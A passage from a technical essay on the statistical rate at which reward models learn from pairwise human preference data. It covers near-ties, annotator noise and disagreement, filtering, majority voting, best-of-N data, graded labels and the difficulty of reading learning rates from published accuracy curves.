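Wavering may also be more common on some prompts than on others. Khorasani and colleagues describe a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which each prompt has its own noise scale q:

η = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/q))

A reward gap of 0.4 with q = 1 gives η = 0.60, and so does a gap of 1.6 with q = 4. A developer cannot tell from the labels whether the rewards and the noise for a prompt have both been multiplied by the same number.

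In this model, a near-tie can come from a small gap or from a noisy prompt, so the density of small gaps no longer determines α. If q varies independently of the gap and has a finite mean, α is still 1, and C is multiplied by the mean of q. Two other cases behave differently:

- Every gap is at least 1 in absolute value, but some prompts are extremely noisy, and the share with noise above q falls as q^(−1/2). Then α = 1/2, even though there are no small gaps.
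- Small gaps occur only on prompts with proportionally small noise, such as factual questions where everyone notices a small error. With Δ = 0.1 and q = 0.05, η is 0.88. If Δ/q never falls below 2, the Massart condition holds even though gaps can be arbitrarily small.

Khorasani and colleagues' method always fits a noise scale between 1/2 and 2. If the true noise stayed within those limits, α would be unchanged, but they chose the limits as part of the design. They could hardly have measured them from the data, because all but one of the 6,765 HelpSteer2 training prompts have only a single response pair. Their method therefore estimates q from features of the prompt, and they do not treat the result as the true annotation noise.

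Stable disagreement can look like noise in this model. In the example with shared and personal reward gaps, the majority's η near a tie behaves as if everyone had the same tastes and the noise scale were 1.65. A high estimated q may therefore mean that a prompt is confusing or that it divides people with firm views.

### Noise or legitimate difference?

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) places labelling tasks on a spectrum of subjectivity. If some annotators miss an arithmetic error, the resulting disagreement is noise that more careful annotation should reduce. But there may be no mistake to correct when annotators disagree about which of two poems is better, and a developer who treats the minority's votes as errors discards information about what people want.

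Even stable disagreement does not have to come from different values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, supportive. Both would answer consistently if asked again, but the remedy for their disagreement may be clearer instructions rather than a personalised model.

Noise also doesn't always cancel out. In a second dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The link between inconsistency and lower ratings may arise partly because people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent. But biased noise can reverse a preference. If 80% of answers are careful and 45% of those favour the long response, while 90% of the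 remaining, careless answers favour it, the long response wins 54% of comparisons.

The two sources of near-ties also require different data, even if the target is the majority's preference. Suppose 52% of people prefer long answers, the rest prefer short ones, and everyone picks the kind they prefer 95% of the time, so that η is 0.518 on prompts like the necklace question. In a random panel of 100 annotators, fewer than 50 will prefer long answers about 31% of the time. More comparisons by that panel would only measure that panel's preferences more precisely. If every annotator instead chose the long answer with probability 0.518, 10,000 labels from the same 100 people would almost always show the right majority.

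Barreto and colleagues' bound also levels off when the number of annotators is fixed, however many comparisons each one makes. It shrinks towards zero only as the number of annotators grows. So when near-ties come from stable disagreement, the n in a learning rate for the majority's preference may be closer to the number of annotators than to the number of comparisons.

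## Does removing or avoiding near-ties make learning faster?

Developers often discard close pairs before training. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that Bai and colleagues, who trained an early chatbot assistant in 2022, kept a comparison only if the crowdworker's preference was stronger than the weakest available level. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) note in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that the Llama 3 team collected four levels of preference and discarded the two weakest.

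Developers can also collect several votes per pair, compare responses that are further apart, or give strong preferences more weight, any of which might reduce the number of comparisons needed. But a method that halves the excess error at every n does not change the exponent. To change the rate, a method has to reduce the error by a factor that grows with n.

### Filtering out close pairs

Suppose a developer knows every η and drops all pairs with |η − 1/2| below h. The remaining pairs satisfy the Massart condition, so the excess error on them falls as V/(2hn), apart from a logarithmic factor. The chatbot will still produce near-ties after training, however, so the error on the full distribution matters too. At worst the model misorders every dropped pair, and each of these adds less than 2h:

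excess error on all pairs ≤ (share kept) × (excess error on kept pairs) + 2h × (share dropped)

In the example with standard normal rewards, h = 0.05 drops 11.3% of pairs, so the second term is at most 1.1 percentage points. The dropped pairs are spread almost evenly between 0 and 0.05 from a tie, so misordering all of them would add about 0.6 points, and ordering them at random would add about 0.3.

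With h = 0.01, the second term is at most 0.05 points, but V/(2hn) is five times as large. Under the Tsybakov condition the second term is of order h^(1+α), and the two terms balance when h is of order n^(−1/(2+α)). The total is then of order

n^(−(1+α)/(2+α))

This is the rate the same learner reaches without any filter, so filtering gains nothing in the exponent.

Filtering out near-ties slightly slows learning for a parametric model of the right form. Near-ties are the most informative pairs about the size of reward gaps, and in the normal example the dropped 11.3% carry about 15% of the information about the weights. The developer would need 18% more comparisons to make up for the loss.

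Filtering can also seem to help more than it does if the developer removes the same near-ties from the test set. The best attainable accuracy then rises by about 2.5 points, and a model's measured accuracy can rise with it even if the model has learned nothing new.

In practice, the developer has to estimate η before filtering. With five votes per pair, a natural rule is to keep pairs with at least four votes on one side. In the normal example, this rule drops 37% of pairs. In nearly a third of the dropped pairs, at least 70% of annotators would favour the same response. Pairs within 0.05 of a tie still make up 6.8% of the kept data, and α is still 1 because pairs arbitrarily close to a tie can pass the filter.

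A reward model can do the filtering instead, but the result depends heavily on which model is used. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that when an older 8-billion-parameter reward model did the filtering, people agreed with 69% of the labels it kept and 57% of those it reversed. With a combination of two stronger models, the figures were 86% and 92%. Reversing a wrong label is different from removing a near-tie, though, and it can help on pairs with a clear winner.

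### Five votes on one pair or one vote on five pairs

Taking a majority vote keeps every pair and makes its label more reliable. With five votes, the majority prefers the first response with probability

η³(10 − 15η + 6η²)

This raises η = 0.80 to 0.94, but η = 0.55 to only 0.59. Near 1/2 the formula is almost a straight line with slope 1.875, so it multiplies a near-tied pair's distance from 1/2 by about 1.875, however small that distance is. α therefore stays the same, and at α = 1 the constant C falls by a factor of 1.875. More votes make the slope steeper, roughly in proportion to the square root of their number, but it stays finite.

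The table compares these options in the normal example. A pair's label probability is the chance that its training label favours the first response, given that the pair is in the training data.

| Training data | Label probability within 0.05 of 1/2 | α |
|---|---|---|
| One vote on every pair | 11.3% of pairs | 1 |
| Majority of five votes on every pair | 6.0% | 1 |
| Majority of five, only pairs with a 4–1 or 5–0 vote | 2.0% | 1 |
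| One vote, only pairs with true η at least 0.05 from 1/2 | 0 | ∞ |

The third row uses the same votes to select pairs and to label them, which exaggerates preferences. Among pairs with η = 0.55 that pass the selection, 66% are labeled in favor of the first response, so the model learns a larger reward gap than the annotators' preferences support.

Five votes also cost five times as much as one. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares training on majority votes with training on every vote separately. It studies a logistic model with m labels on each of n examples, and measures the variance of the estimated weight direction. With normally distributed features, for which α = 1, the variance falls as 1/(nm) if the learner uses every vote, but only as 1/(n√m) if it uses majority votes.

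In this model, it therefore makes no difference whether a fixed total of nm votes falls on a few pairs or many, as long as the learner keeps the votes separate. Taking majorities reduces statistical efficiency by a factor of about √m. Cheng and colleagues explain that a majority label is informative only if its outcome is uncertain, which requires the pair to be within about 1/√m of a tie.

In the normal example, a majority label from five votes (m = 5) carries about as much Fisher information as 2.6 separate votes. The equivalent is 3.5 votes very close to a tie and fewer on clearer pairs. With 1,000 features and 100,000 votes, the predicted excess error is about 0.4 points if each vote is on a different pair, and about 0.7 points if the votes are combined into majority labels on 20,000 pairs.

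Cheng and colleagues also vary the margin exponent α. For a fixed number of examples, the variance with majority votes falls as m^(−(1−α/2)), where m is the number of votes per example. When α is close to 0, majorities are almost as good as separate votes. At α = 2, extra votes do not reduce this variance, because so few pairs have an uncertain majority. A developer who has already removed most near-ties therefore has the least to gain from majority labels.

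One argument for majorities is that they continue to reduce the variance as 1/√m even if the logistic formula is wrong, for instance because annotators differ in how noisy they are. Extra separate votes on the same examples eventually stop reducing it in that case. This is a good reason to use majorities if the votes already exist, but a weaker reason to buy the votes, because five votes per pair leave only a fifth as many pairs and reduce the variance per pair by a factor of only about √5.

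### Choosing responses further apart

A developer can avoid near-ties before anyone votes by generating responses that differ more in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* suggests comparing responses to different prompts, which widens the spread of rewards. A wider spread reduces C but leaves α at 1, as in the earlier normal example.

Best-of-N selection changes more than the spread. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee and colleagues first analyse an idealised version in which an oracle picks the best of N responses without error, and the rejected response is a separate random draw from the same model. Let F be the share of the model's responses that are worse than a given response. If rewards vary continuously, their formula for what Bradley–Terry training learns from unlimited data reduces to

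learned reward = (N − 1)·log F + constant

The learned gap between any two responses grows linearly with N. A response at the 90th percentile scores 0.59 higher than the median response at N = 2 and 4.1 higher at N = 8. When the two are paired in the data, the better one is chosen 64% of the time at N = 2 and 98% at N = 8.

We can use the formula to count near-ties. For two random responses from the model, the chance that this probability is within 0.05 of 1/2 is 18% at N = 2 and 2.8% at N = 8. For small t, the share within t is about 4t/(N − 1), so a larger N reduces C but leaves α at 1. (The earlier result of α = N − 1 concerned the best–worst pairs themselves. Here the pairs are ordinary ones, on which a developer would test the model.)

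Under this formula, the learned reward depends only on a response's rank, so it preserves the order of the responses but not the size of the differences between them. The reward gap between the 1st and 10th percentiles is 24 times as large as the gap between the 90th and 99th, so the model separates bad responses far more sharply than good ones. Pairing the best of N with the worst of another N separates good responses from each other as sharply as bad ones, because log F in the formula becomes log(F/(1 − F)). In both cases, the learned reward no longer shows what share of people prefer one response to another.

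In RLHF with a KL penalty, multiplying all rewards by N − 1 has the same effect on the best chatbot as dividing the penalty λ by N − 1, so a developer who increases N without adjusting λ lets the chatbot move further from the reference model.

In practice, both responses usually come from the same N candidates. The better one then always wins, so the learned gaps would grow without limit. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the model's rewards are bounded, its gaps approach those of the idealised version as N grows.

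A large N also has a drawback, measured by connectivity. Connectivity is low when two reward functions that differ on the test pairs are almost indistinguishable on the training pairs, so the data cannot show which one is right. Best-of-N data concentrate on comparisons with the very best responses, and the bounds on connectivity contain terms that shrink exponentially in N.

They tested the trade-off on synthetic data with 20 random seeds. With few comparisons, larger N gave higher accuracy. From 8,192 comparisons on, N = 2 did at least as well, and at 131,072 it was up to 10 points more accurate than N = 8. On prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, with a reward model as the oracle, 2,048 comparisons at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 at N = 2. The advantage again shrank with more data, though N = 2 did not overtake. If a larger N had improved the exponent, its advantage in the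 number of comparisons needed should have grown. Larger N seems instead to improve the constant while making coverage worse.

### Using preference strength in the loss

Instead of dropping weak preferences, a developer can give them less influence. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues compared three losses, where g is the learned reward of the preferred response minus that of the other and m is 1, 2 or 3 for slightly better, better and much better:

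- regular Bradley–Terry, −log σ(g), where σ is the logistic function
- margin Bradley–Terry, −log σ(g − m), which asks for a larger gap when the preference is stronger
- scaled Bradley–Terry, −m·log σ(g), which counts a strong preference up to three times.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch with each of the three losses and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs with a known better response. The scores were 91.5, 91.5 and 92.7. Starting from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings raised them to 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7. All three losses used data from which the pairs with zero averages had been removed, so the scores compare ways of weighting the remaining pairs.

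Scaling can change which response the model scores higher. Suppose 60% of annotators find the first response slightly better and 40% find the second much better. The scaled loss gives the two sides total weights of 0.6 and 1.2, so the model learns to score the second response higher, even though most annotators prefer the first. A developer aiming for a high average reward may want this, but it increases the excess error as defined here. If both sides express equally strong preferences, a margin preserves the order and only widens the reward gaps. A margin of 1 makes small gaps nearly twice as large.

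Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that the developer has to make up the values of m. Their method treats the answers as ordered categories and learns the thresholds between them together with the rewards. They compared it with the margin loss, the scaled loss and soft labels, which replace each answer with a fixed probability. The tests used three base models, two datasets (HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3) and two benchmarks (RewardBench and RM-Bench). The symmetric version of their method had the best average in 7 of the 12 comparisons. The scaled loss beat the margin loss in five of six comparisons on RewardBench but only two of six on RM-Bench, so neither was clearly better.

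In a separate comparison with plain Bradley–Terry, the learned thresholds reduced errors on RewardBench from 433 to 282. The average reward gap in the remaining errors was also much smaller, at 0.5 instead of 3.8. Part of this drop may only reflect a smaller reward scale, because the method penalises large thresholds and so keeps all its gaps small. The results barely changed when Afsharrad and colleagues shifted every label by one level, so the method does not seem to depend on the exact wording annotators chose. Other ways of using graded labels have helped less. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), labelling responses as good, normal or bad changed the average over four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points.

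Khorasani and colleagues use preference strengths in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Adding only fixed margins helped little. On 800 prompts, a chatbot trained this way beat one trained with ordinary DPO 50.6% of the time with a small base model and 54.8% with a larger one. With the larger model, their full method, which also corrects for response length and fits a noise scale to each prompt, won 65.3% of the time, compared with 56.6% when every prompt had the same noise scale. A reward model judged the responses and each method was trained only once, so the ranking of similar methods is uncertain.

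None of these experiments varies the number of comparisons, so all of the gains could be improvements in the constant rather than the rate. The theory of graded labels doesn't establish a faster rate either. Liu and colleagues assume that an annotator's answer, converted to a number between 0 and 1, equals η on average. Under this assumption, they prove that finer answers never increase the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a set of models fits random noise. The proof bounds one complexity by another at the same n.

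In one simulation, a large reward model supplied the "true" preference probability η for each pair. A small Llama model trained on one simulated vote per pair scored 76.7% on RewardBench. It scored 81.0% when trained on five-level labels and 81.9% when trained on η itself. A developer could approach 81.9% by collecting many votes per pair, but would have to compare that gain with the gain from using those votes on new pairs.

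### Do close pairs help or hurt at equal data size?

Several experiments hold the number of pairs fixed and vary how close the pairs are to ties. Liu and colleagues trained two small models on 32,768 pairs, varying the share labelled as ties from 0% to 100%. For pairs labelled as ties, the loss pushed the predicted probability towards 1/2.

| Tied pairs | Llama, same source | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same source | Gemma, RewardBench |
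|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

With 75% ties, only 8,192 pairs indicate which response is better, yet the model is about as accurate as one trained on four times as many such pairs. Either the ties compensate for the missing comparisons by showing which differences in the text do not matter, or accuracy at this size hardly depends on the number of pairs. Training on the 8,192 untied pairs alone would distinguish between these explanations. With only ties, the model can minimize the loss by giving every response the same score, so it does not learn to rank them.

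Results for DPO seem to conflict. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) grouped UltraFeedback pairs into three sets by the difference between the two responses' ratings, then drew 5,000 pairs from each. Chatbots trained on pairs with larger differences won more comparisons. But *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) got its best results by keeping the 10–15% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps, and *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) also recommends annotating pairs with small predicted gaps.

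The conflict largely disappears because the studies measured different gaps. Pang and colleagues used ratings from language models, which are a rough measure of how close two responses really are. The implicit reward gap in DPO measures how far one chatbot's training has separated the responses. It can be small on a pair with η = 0.95 that the chatbot has not yet learned, and such a pair is worth training on. The source of the labels also matters. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* used a synthetic oracle in place of people, and if an oracle always picks the response with the higher score, its label on a near-tie is as reliable as any other.

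*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) tested both ideas on the same data, keeping 40% of the pairs, or about 24,000. Selecting pairs with a large gap between a separate reward model's scores improved the chatbot, and so did selecting pairs with a small gap between the chatbot's own implicit rewards. A measure that combined the two did best on every benchmark. This suggests that the best pairs are those where one response is clearly better but the chatbot's implicit rewards don't yet reflect that.

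How much a developer discards also matters. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), the choice between two filters made almost no difference when they removed the 20% or 40% of pairs with the smallest score differences. Removing 90% made performance plummet. This may have happened because close pairs were lost, as the paper suggests, or simply because only a tenth of the data remained.

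Some of the benefit of filtering probably comes from removing wrong labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) removed pairs when a separate reward model disagreed with the labelled order, and DPO improved on almost all benchmarks. Many of the original labels came from GPT-4's ratings, which in UltraFeedback agree with human judgments only 59–68% of the time. This filter would remove a pair with η = 0.9 if its label were reversed, but keep a near-tie whose label happened to match the reward model's order.

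Close pairs can also cause a problem specific to DPO. Training on two very similar responses can make both less likely, including the preferred one. Pang and colleagues therefore used DPO only on pairs with larger rating differences, then trained the chatbot to imitate the preferred response in the 7,387 closest pairs. This raised the length-adjusted win rate from 9.4% to 14.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a chatbot's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's, but lowered the win rate from 20.4% to 16.6% on another benchmark, Arena-Hard. Imitation doesn't use the rejected response, so the closest pairs served mainly as examples of good answers, and it hardly mattered which of the two responses was preferred.

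## Do held-out accuracy curves show a slow or a fast rate?

A developer can look for the rate directly by training reward models on more and more comparisons and testing each one on held-out pairs. If the theory applies, accuracy follows

accuracy = a − b·n^(−c)

Here a is the accuracy that the model approaches with unlimited data, b sets how far below a the accuracy starts, and c is 1/2 at the slow rate and larger at a fast one. If the model can represent the right ordering, a is the best attainable accuracy, and otherwise it is lower.

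### Several explanations for one curve

The rate is hard to identify because the developer has to estimate a, the best attainable accuracy, from the same curve. Suppose a is 75% and the excess error falls at the slow rate from 4 points at 10,000 comparisons. A curve with the fast rate (c = 1) and a = 74.2% would look almost the same.

| Comparisons | c = 1/2, a = 75% | c = 1, a = 74.2% |
|---|---|---|
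| 10,000 | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| 40,000 | 73.0% | 73.4% |
| 160,000 | 74.0% | 74.0% |

The last column could reflect annotators who disagree slightly more often, or a model that learns fast but cannot represent some of what people want and so levels off 0.8 points short of 75%. A flattening curve is therefore compatible with a fast rate, a low ceiling or a misspecified model.

Knowing a would help, but 73% agreement between annotators only places the best attainable accuracy within an 11-point range, and a difference of 0.8 points is enough to change the apparent rate. Annotator agreement is also not evidence of what a particular model can represent.

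### How many test pairs would separate the rates?

With 2,000 held-out pairs and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 1 percentage point. Even if the developer knew a and b exactly, the predictions for c = 1/2 and c = 1 at 40,000 comparisons would differ by only 1 point. If a and b are unknown, the difference is only 0.4 points.

Testing every model on the same pairs reduces the noise, because a pair on which two models agree doesn't affect the difference between their accuracies. If they disagree on 15% of 2,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference is 0.9 points, compared with 1.4 for separate test sets.

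The next table shows how many held-out pairs, each labeled once, are needed for an 80% chance of rejecting c = 1 at the 5% level. We assume that the slow curve above is the true one and that any two models disagree on 15% of pairs.

| Training sizes | Gap at the middle size after refitting a and b | Pairs in each separate test set | Pairs in a shared test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, 40,000 and 160,000 | 0.4 points | 154,000 | 62,000 |
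| 2,500, 20,000 and 160,000 | 1.0 points | 24,000 | 9,600 |
| 625, 10,000 and 160,000 | 2.1 points | 6,200 | 2,500 |

Starting from a smaller training set helps most, but only if the formula already holds there. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that reward models of every size tested improved very little on near-chance loss with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A curve that starts at 625 comparisons might therefore measure this early period rather than how fast the model learns afterwards.

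The developer needs fewer labels if it skips pairs on which all the models agree. Three models disagree on 22.5% of pairs, so the 62,000 pairs in the first design need about 14,000 labels and the 9,600 in the second need about 2,200. If these contested pairs typically have η around 0.6, collecting five votes on each would reduce the first design to about 14,000 pairs, of which 3,200 are contested. Those would still take 16,000 votes, so repeated labeling reduces the number of prompts and responses needed but doesn't save annotators' time.

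Training also adds noise. If accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs on different samples of comparisons, the first design needs about eight runs at each size, even if the test set adds no noise, and the second needs two. Three sizes are also only enough to choose between two fixed values of c. To estimate c, the developer needs at least four sizes, because three points determine a, b and c exactly and leave no data to check the fit.

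### What pretraining does to the curve

Reward models start from pretrained language models, which changes what the theory predicts. In the earlier example with normal rewards, the excess error was about 0.39·(d−1)/n, where d is the number of features. If d were the number of weights in a large model, billions of comparisons would not be enough. Fine-tuning works with far fewer, presumably because the pretrained model already computes most of the useful features and training only adjusts how they combine. The effective d would then be much smaller than the number of weights, but nobody knows its value.

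A smaller d changes only b, unless d depends on n. If a larger dataset lets the model use more of its features, so that the effective d grows as √n, then d/n falls only as n^(−1/2). The curve would then show the slow rate even though near-ties were no more common.

Pretraining can also make a fast rate look slow. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) measures the benefit of pretraining as an amount of effective data. In the simplest version, pretraining has the same effect as adding a fixed number m of comparisons, and the excess error falls as (n + m)^(−c). With c = 1 and m = 20,000, an excess error of 4 points at 10,000 comparisons falls to 2 points at 40,000, the same drop as at the slow rate. The difference shows only with more data. At 160,000 comparisons, the excess error is 0.7 points, compared with 1.0 at the slow rate.

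*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that pretraining works like extra data. The researchers first trained models on votes from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, then fine-tuned them on one of three preference datasets. For a 7-billion-parameter model, pretraining on the StackExchange votes raised accuracy on human votes from Chatbot Arena by 1.6 points when the fine-tuning dataset had about 7,000 pairs, and by 0.6 points when it had 100,000 or 800,000.

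The same experiment shows how slowly accuracy can rise. Without the forum votes, the three datasets gave accuracies of 63.3%, 63.2% and 66.2%, a rise of about 3 points for a hundredfold increase in data. This is not a proper learning curve, though, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and labellers.

### Published learning curves

The most detailed recent curve comes from *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, which trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Each trained model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the paper measured how much this selection improved the scores the 70-billion-parameter model gave the responses.

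For the smallest model, the improvement followed √(log n) with an R² of 0.992 and log n with an R² of 0.990. Both formulas grow without limit, and neither contains an exponent c. The result also concerns the quality of the chosen responses, which depends on how well a model ranks the very best ones. A model can get better at ranking those with little change in its accuracy on ordinary pairs.

In the main version of this experiment, the response with the higher score always won, so every pair had η = 0 or 1 apart from exact ties, and the Massart condition held by design. In a second version, the labels followed Bradley–Terry, which brought back near-ties. The √(log n) formula still fitted well, with an R² of 0.951 (log n reached 0.954). If a curve has nearly the same shape with and without near-ties, its shape is weak evidence of how common they are.

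*CDRRM* (2026) reports a curve that flattens early. It trains one model to write a list of criteria for each comparison and another to judge the responses against those criteria. The judge improved markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 training samples, then stayed level up to 20,000. For the model that writes the criteria, the average score rose only from 85.6 with 1,000 samples to 86.0 with 12,000. A slow rate with a ceiling of 86.2 fits these two scores exactly, and so does c = 1 with a ceiling of 86.0.

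Two studies from 2025 use much more data but report loss, the average penalty on the probabilities a model gives to held-out labels. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 1.5 million votes from Chatbot Arena. The loss on 41,507 held-out votes fell as the training data grew, and the researchers describe the improvement as a power law. That test set is large enough for the second design in the table above and nearly large enough for the first.

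However, we cannot use the study to find c, for two reasons. First, the models predict which chatbot will win from the prompt alone, so their ceiling is lower than a reward model's. Second, a power law in loss does not give the exponent for accuracy. If a parametric model has the right form, its excess loss falls as 1/n whether near-ties are common or rare, but the rate for its accuracy depends on the margin exponent α.

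Wang and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million StackExchange pairs. The loss fell as a power law on tests with deliberately flawed responses. On three tests of subjective preference, labelled by Chatbot Arena visitors, trained annotators and GPT-4, the loss soon levelled off or rose. They suspect that forum voters and the test labellers have different preferences, for example about answer length. If so, the model converges to the forum's ordering of responses, and a is the accuracy of that ordering on labels from a different source.

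Their results also show why one exponent may not describe a whole curve. On held-out forum pairs where voters preferred the longer response, accuracy was 82% very early in training and then hardly changed. On pairs where voters preferred the shorter response, accuracy started at 57% and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs. The overall curve averages the two, so its apparent exponent depends on the proportion of each kind of pair in the held-out set.

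Adding data from new sources can change a as well as n. *Skywork-Reward-V2* trained a model on each of the popular public preference datasets and on all of them combined, and none of them beat a model trained on the paper's own curated data. The choice of test matters too. Wang and colleagues, who introduced HelpSteer3-Preference, criticise RewardBench because the best models already exceed 95% and superficial cues give away some answers. In some maths problems, for instance, only the correct response puts its answer in a box. A model that picks up such a cue gains accuracy without learning anything about preferences.

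Older studies come closer to the curve we need, because they report accuracy against the number of human comparisons. Bai and colleagues trained models with up to 52 billion parameters, and in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) they fitted the accuracy of those trained only on helpfulness data with

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007·log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015·log(D/80,000)

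where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds about 1 point. The formula has no ceiling, so it can only describe a limited range.

On the curve a − b·n^(−c), the slope against the natural logarithm of n is c times the remaining excess error, b·n^(−c). At 80,000 comparisons the slope is 1.5 points, so the excess error is 3 points if c = 1/2 and 1.5 points if c = 1. For a model with 10¹¹ parameters, the ceiling would be 75% if c = 1/2 and 73.5% if c = 1, and either is plausible.

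A straight line on a logarithmic scale does not rule out c = 1, even though the slope should shrink as the error does. If pretraining is worth m comparisons, the slope at c = 1 stays within 25% of its maximum from n = m/3 to n = 3m, so a fast curve looks nearly straight over that ninefold range. Bai and colleagues also found quite different curves on a dataset of summaries, with a sharp change in behaviour between models of a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, so the formula is not a general law.

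*WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to answer questions by searching the web, found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%. If that means percentage points, the excess error before the doubling was 6.1 points at the slow rate or 3.6 points at c = 1. Again, we could tell which rate applies only if we knew the accuracy ceiling independently.

None of these curves can distinguish c = 1/2 from c = 1. Those with human test labels have no known ceiling, and the others measure something other than accuracy on the preferences the model was trained to predict.

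### Accuracy by margin

Some studies instead break accuracy down by how far apart two responses are. *ReFigBench* had GPT-5.4 score reconstructed figures from 0 to 100, then compared how the scores ranked each pair with 2,990 human votes that favoured one of the two.

| Difference between the two scores | Votes | Agreement, one scoring run | Agreement, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 points | 306 | 46.7% | 53.2% |
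| 2 to 5 | 610 | 58.2% | 60.7% |
| 5 to 10 | 816 | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| 10 or more | 1,258 | 87.0% | 90.9% |

(The vote counts are for the single run.)

Agreement rises from chance to 87.0% as the score difference grows, which fits the expectation that close pairs are hard to predict. However, the score difference measures how far apart the judge places two responses, and people may see them differently, so the table doesn't show how much of the judge's error on pairs below 2 points is excess error. If people are also evenly split on those pairs, the best attainable accuracy is about 50% and the judge has almost no excess error, but if people nearly always agree on them, its excess error is more than 40 points.

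Part of the gradient comes from the judge's inconsistency. Its score for the same figure varies by about 3 points between runs, and averaging three runs raises overall agreement from 72% to about 75%. The votes are the same, so this gain cannot come from a change in people's preferences.

Selecting pairs by human preference strength leads to a similar problem. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of 291 "much better" votes with a logistic model of 12 features. The standard error of 2.6 points is larger than most of the differences between rates considered here. For 12 weights and about 230 training pairs in each round, the formula for normal rewards gives about 2 points of excess error from limited data. Any larger shortfall would come mainly from what the features miss, and more comparisons would not remove it.

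We cannot infer the rate from a gradient of this kind because it appears at every stage of learning. Any calibrated model is right more often when its predicted gap is larger, whether it learned from 1,000 comparisons or a million, and whether its excess error is falling slowly or fast. The *ReFigBench* judge was not trained on these votes, so its results cannot show how accuracy changes with the number of training votes.

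The same breakdown would be informative if a developer repeated it at several training sizes and grouped pairs by an independent estimate of η. Suppose four times as many comparisons halved the width of the band around η = 1/2 where the model is close to chance. If the share of pairs in that band also halved, as α = 1 implies, the excess error would fall by a factor of four, which is the n^(−1) rate. If the share stayed the same, the excess error would only halve.
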